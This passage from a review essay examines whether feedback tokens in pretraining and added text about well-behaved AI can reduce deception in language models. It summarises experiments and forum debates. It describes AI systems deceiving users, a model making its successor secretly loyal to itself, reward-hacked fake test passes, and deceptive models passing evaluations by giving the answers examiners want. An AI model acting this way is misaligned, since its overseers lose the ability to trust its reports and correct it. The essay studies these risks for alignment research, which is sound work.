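Dangerous knowledge calls for a different balance of errors. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues' word list caught about 98 per cent of the relevant documents in their tests, but between 42 and 56 per cent of the documents it flagged were harmless. That share was probably higher on the web, where relevant documents are much rarer than in the test sets. The researchers accepted these false alarms to avoid missing dangerous documents, and scores on general tests hardly fell. But such tests might not show the loss of a narrow field of harmless biology, and restoring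 that knowledge would mean training on the removed documents.

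## Could feedback tokens prevent deception and other misaligned aims?

Feedback tokens might reduce the deception that a language model picks up from human writing, if a scorer can recognise it. None of the experiments described so far tested this, because none of their tokens marked deception. Two forum posts from 2023 argue that the method should work on deception too. The closest experiment, *Alignment Pretraining*, used no feedback tokens. It cut misaligned choices in base models from 45 to 9 per cent by adding text about well-behaved AI systems to the training data.

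### The optimistic argument

In the post about their 2023 work, Korbak and colleagues argue that developers have overestimated how inevitable misalignment is in a pretrained model. On their view much of it comes from an objective that rewards imitating everything. Roger Dearnaley (2023), in *How to Control an LLM's Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)*, applies the method to deceit. The combined argument has four steps:

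1. Models learn undesirable behaviour by imitating text.
2. A scorer can recognise that behaviour in text.
3. Labels throughout pretraining teach a model to separate it from acceptable behaviour.
4. The separation lasts when people use the model or train it further.

Dearnaley proposes using a classifier to tag every sentence in which the writer deceives someone or recommends deceit. When the trained model generates text, the developers record the probability of the deceit tag, as a warning that the model was about to deceive, and then set it to zero. He suggests similar tags for power-seeking, criminality and psychopathy. In his view, a language model has no aims and only simulates the people and characters who might have written a text, so blocking the tag keeps it from simulating deceitful ones. He expects this to work up to about human-level AI.

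Korbak and colleagues give further reasons to expect conditional pretraining to produce fewer dangerous aims than reinforcement learning. The model only learns to predict the next token, which may be too simple an objective to produce long-term goals. The training text is fixed, so the model can't influence what it trains on next. Catastrophic acts also have a very low probability in human writing. In their post, they ask readers to treat the more speculative conclusions as hypotheses.

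### Does misbehaviour come from text?

Some misaligned behavior clearly comes from imitating the training text. Korbak and colleagues point out that models tend to continue faulty code with more faulty code and to agree with opinions in the prompt, because text written by people is consistent in the same way. Some of these failures get worse as models get better at prediction.

Evidence from a much larger system also supports the claim that pretraining matters. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* considers two explanations for harmful behaviour by Claude models acting as agents. Either post-training had accidentally rewarded the behaviour, or it came from the pretrained model and post-training had failed to discourage it. Anthropic now thinks the second is largely responsible. Nearly all the alignment training at the time of Claude 4 consisted of ordinary chat. However, this is the company's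 own diagnosis, and it covers only one kind of failure.

Other misbehaviour may arise without any example in the training text. In the Anthropic study mentioned in the previous section, models that learned to cheat on tasks went on to misbehave more widely. A model rewarded for passing tests can discover a way to fake a pass that nobody has described, and labels on old web pages can't penalise it for that. One critic of work on pretraining data objected more generally that power helps with almost any goal. A capable agent could work this out even if its training data contained no stories of treacherous machines.

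The safety advantages that Korbak and colleagues list apply to a model that has had only conditional pretraining. They expected developers to keep using reinforcement learning, though less of it, which would again train the model on its own output. The order of later stages might matter too. Cam, in *Cam's Shortform*, a series of forum notes, suggests that the developers of Qwen3, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 probably applied reinforcement learning on checkable tasks before preference training. Extensive training of this kind could set a model's goals before the alignment stage begins. If this conjecture is right, the effect of a tag learned in pretraining would have to last through the stage most likely to create new aims.

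### Can a scorer recognise deception?

A toxicity classifier can usually judge an insult from the words alone, but deception depends on facts outside the sentence and on what the writer knew. "The rye bread has sold out" is honest if the shelves are empty, a mistake if the baker forgot the loaves in the back, and a lie if the baker is saving those loaves for a friend. A classifier that reads only the sentence has to give it the same label in all three cases.

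Surrounding text helps when it exposes the lie, as in a novel or a court report. A scorer will therefore catch exposed lies more often than successful ones. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 statements are lies, and that the context exposes half of them. The scorer tags 90 per cent of the exposed lies, 5 per cent of the hidden ones and 1 per cent of honest statements. These rates are invented. A model that perfectly imitated the untagged statements would write in these proportions:

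| | All statements | Untagged statements |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 9,800 | 9,702 |
| Exposed lies | 100 | 10 |
| Hidden lies | 100 | 95 |
| Lies as a share of the total | 2% | 1.1% |

Lying falls by nearly half, but nine in ten of the remaining lies now look honest. Developers who graded the model with the same scorer would find no lies.

Dearnaley answers that the task is easier than catching a deceptive AI, because the scorer only has to catch lies by people who wrote in the past and can't adapt to it. He suggests using a strong language model as the scorer, training a smaller one to copy its judgments, and inspecting samples to see which lies it misses. Korbak and colleagues similarly expect better scorers from adversarial training and methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides to help a human judge. Better scorers would surely catch more lies, but a person inspecting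 a sample can't count lies that nobody has exposed.

A reader asked why developers shouldn't classify the finished model's output and penalise deceit. Dearnaley replied that the two approaches could be combined, but that penalising a model's own lies might train it to lie more subtly, whereas labelling old web pages doesn't teach the people who wrote them to lie better. This is one of the better arguments for his proposal, but it favours labelling fixed human text over correcting the model's own output. A developer could avoid the same danger by fine-tuning on labelled human text after pretraining.

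Another reader objected that a model unable to write "bad" text couldn't explain why something is bad or warn anyone about it. Dearnaley answered that the scorer should tag deceit but not honest discussion of it. For example, the sentence "He told customers the bread had sold out, with six loaves under the counter" reports a lie truthfully, so it should have no tag. This distinction seems right, but drawing it is much harder for a scorer than rating toxicity, and it requires more context than the single sentences that Korbak and colleagues scored.

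Even if a scorer labelled deception in human writing perfectly, a model trained on those labels might still deceive users. The labels depend on what each writer knew, but the model has to apply the same concept to what it knows itself. It might do so, or it might only learn how deceitful people typically write and go on misleading users in another style. The method also requires developers to list the kinds of misbehaviour they want to tag, and Dearnaley accepts that it probably won't cover new kinds that a superhuman system invents.

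### Would the labels separate honest from deceptive characters?

Early results are encouraging for toxicity, where marking lowered the misalignment score nearly thirteenfold. But toxicity is visible in what a character writes, whereas a patient deceiver may behave perfectly until it has something to gain. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes the problem. A model at the start of post-training might take the "AI assistant" to be a sincerely aligned character or one that only pretends to be aligned. If both characters would answer every training prompt identically, post-training can't correct a wrong choice.

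Bayes' rule shows why. Let S be the sincere character, D the deceptive one and u the assistant's text so far. The odds between them are

p(D | u) / p(S | u) = [p(u | D) / p(u | S)] · [p(D) / p(S)]

If both characters are equally likely to write u, the first ratio on the right is 1 and the odds don't change. Putting a "good" token before each sentence doesn't help, because a scorer would approve both characters' sentences. The deceit tag becomes likely only when the text contains some sign of deceit.

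Pretraining could change the starting odds, p(D)/p(S), by supplying more text about AI systems that stay honest. A commenter's suggestion in the discussion under *Pretraining on Aligned AI Data Dramatically Reduces Misalignment* (2026), a later post by Dearnaley, is to make such text more convincing by adding very long stories, some set centuries ahead, in which the AI has obvious chances to betray people and never does. If a deceptive character would take each chance with probability h, then n refusals multiply the odds of deception by (1 − h)ⁿ. With h at 0.1 and 20 chances, the odds fall to about an eighth of their starting value. If a deceptive character would wait for a better chance than any in the stories, h is zero and the stories don't change the odds.

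A deceit tag also lets the developers, or anyone else, ask for deceit. One reader of Dearnaley's post worried that a bug or leaked parameters could produce a "maximally misaligned" system. Dearnaley agreed that releasing a model with a working criminality tag would be unwise. He suggested training a second model to copy the first with criminal behaviour permanently switched off, though it would then be bad at crime fiction. A reader of the post by Korbak and colleagues had proposed replacing half of the "bad" text with random noise to make the model's "bad" mode useless. Another guessed that this would also damage the "good" mode, since a model trained on marked text learns from the "bad" text too. Korbak and colleagues hadn't systematically compared the abilities of the two modes.

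Developers also cannot assume that the separation has lasted just because a model shows no misbehaviour in tests after further training. Dubiński and colleagues found that misbehaviour can persist but appear only when something in the context triggers it.

### What happens when models read about AI?

*Alignment Pretraining*, by Tice, Radmard and colleagues, tests whether training on text about AI systems changes how a model behaves when it acts as an AI system. The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of longer, higher-quality text. One model had the ordinary data. For another, they removed documents that mentioned AI, using a list of terms that flagged about 9 per cent of the pretraining data. Two more had the ordinary data plus about 1 per cent synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes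 situations for one model and behaving well in them for the other.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI designs its successor and can make it follow the developers' goals or make it secretly loyal to the AI's own values. For 2,671 questions, drawn from articles and podcasts about AI safety, the researchers had generated synthetic documents about similar situations. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

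All four models then had identical post-training, with 2.15 million sample conversations followed by preference training. These are the rates of misaligned choices on the questions drawn from articles:

| Pretraining data | Base model | After post-training | Same, told to be "helpful, honest, and harmless" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Text about AI removed | 30.9% | 30.8% | 27.7% |
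| Badly behaved AI added | 50.8% | 26.9% | 20.9% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |

Adding good examples worked far better than removing the bad ones, and most of the advantage remained after post-training. The advantage also extended to the textbook questions, where the base model's rate fell from 40 to 6 per cent. However, adding good examples lowered average scores on seven tests of ability by two to four percentage points.

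The results for documents about badly behaved AI are harder to explain. They raised the base model's misalignment rate only slightly, and not at all on the textbook questions. After post-training, the model trained on them did better than the one trained on ordinary data. The researchers suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to target in post-training, much as Li and colleagues argued about toxic text. When the same kind of documents appeared only in the last tenth or last hundredth of base-model training, misalignment rates were still about 45 per cent after post-training.

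This experiment somewhat resembles labelling, because many of the documents about good conduct show an AI considering a misaligned action and rejecting it, which includes a judgement of the action in ordinary prose. But these documents are new text, and the researchers didn't tag the existing stories about bad AI. Comparing training on those stories with and without tags would test what feedback tokens contribute.

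A model could also score well on these questions without being honest. Tice and colleagues gave them to GPT-5.2, which chose the misaligned action less than 1 per cent of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99 per cent of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. A capable model can therefore easily tell which answer is which, so a deceptive one could pass by choosing the answer its examiners want. The 6.9-billion-parameter models were probably too weak for such a strategy, so their scores do reflect what they had learned to expect of an AI assistant. But we can't infer from those scores whether the same data would prevent deception in a model able to plan it.

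### Did the effect survive more training?

Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their post-trained models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. Misalignment rates stayed near their post-training levels for every pretraining mixture. This is reassuring about harmless fine-tuning, but it doesn't show that pretraining made alignment more durable, because the ordinary model also kept its improvement from post-training.

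In an earlier round of the experiments, with about 120 million tokens of such fine-tuning, the models pretrained on ordinary data and those given added text about bad AI largely returned to their base-model rates, while those with favourable pretraining kept their alignment or improved. Had it held up, this result would have been strong support for intervening early. The researchers report no sign of the reversion in the later models, which used more synthetic text and longer fine-tuning.

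After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports recommendations, all four models gave misaligned answers on unrelated subjects, and no pretraining mixture made them consistently more resistant. The experiment also included no reinforcement learning, so it can't show whether the effect of good examples in pretraining would last if later training rewarded cheating.

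Incomplete post-training can also make such documents less effective. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) examines the late-stage version of the method, in which, between pretraining and post-training, developers train the model on documents about alignment. The documents helped when post-training fully specified the wanted behaviour. They did not make up for even small errors in that specification or produce the expected good behaviour in situations that post-training had left out. A developer worried about deception would want help in those situations, because nobody can list every opportunity to deceive in advance.

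### Order or content?

When Tice and colleagues asked for comments on their early results, one reader wanted to know whether the improvement came from the order of the data or just its content. He thought there was about an even chance that adding the same documents to a finished base model, before post-training, would work as well. He also suspected that much of the effect came from the similarity between the documents and the test questions.

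The February 2026 version of the paper answers most of the first question. The researchers trained the ordinary base model on another billion tokens, half of them from documents about good conduct. After post-training, this model showed about nine-tenths of the reduction seen in the model that had such documents throughout, with about a tenth as much synthetic text. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the two models had rates of 9.4 and 9.3 per cent.

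So content explains nearly all of this result. O'Brien and colleagues' paper on the quarantine token cites a July 2026 study by Cho, Tice and colleagues that has the same conclusion in its title, *Constitutional midtraining: Content presence drives alignment gains*. Timing may still matter for other kinds of feedback, since early reflections had an advantage in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*.

The improvement on the textbook questions only partly resolves the suspicion about similarity. It shows that the model didn't need documents about the same scenarios, but the same language model wrote both sets of questions, on closely related subjects. Fiction about kind and steadfast AI characters, added late in training, reduced misaligned choices much less. The researchers think this may be because stories contain less direct description of how an AI should act, or because they were less similar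 to the test.

Developers have also chosen to add documents late in training. Anthropic reports that it trains Claude on documents based on its constitution, on high-quality chat examples and in a varied set of reinforcement learning environments. Each of the three lowers misalignment on honeypot tests, which are staged situations that tempt a model to misbehave. Dearnaley welcomed the news in *Claude is now alignment pretrained* (2026), though "midtrained" is acknowledged in the discussion there to be more accurate. None of these methods relies on a feedback token.

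### Labels are hard to revise

Developers may not discover a model's deception until the model is in use. If the scorer missed a form of deceit, or nobody thought to tag it, correcting the labels then means repeating the pretraining.

A reader of the post by Korbak and colleagues raised this difficulty and suggested prototyping the labels by fine-tuning, testing them thoroughly, and using them in pretraining only for the final version. Korbak and colleagues agreed that this was a good point and added that reinforcement learning, unlike labelling, needs new ratings whenever the model produces new output. Dearnaley similarly suggests saving up changes until a developer has to pretrain again anyway to update a model's knowledge. He also suggests having a trained model retag a sample of its data under a slightly altered definition, to see what a revision would change before making it.

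Prototyping would catch gross errors, such as a scorer that tags every warning about fraud as fraud. It is less reliable for choosing between good candidates, because a result at one stage may not predict the result at another. In the experiments of Tice and colleagues, the base model that saw the documents late in training made misaligned choices 0.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.2 per cent for the model that saw them throughout. After post-training, the order reversed by a small margin, so a team that had chosen between them earlier would have picked the wrong one.

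The workaround also weakens the case for labelling in pretraining at all. If a fine-tuned prototype behaves well enough to guide the final run, the developers need a reason to pay for that run, such as better resistance to hostile prompts or later training. There is some evidence of such a benefit for toxicity and harmful requests, but no one has yet built a prototype that addresses deception.
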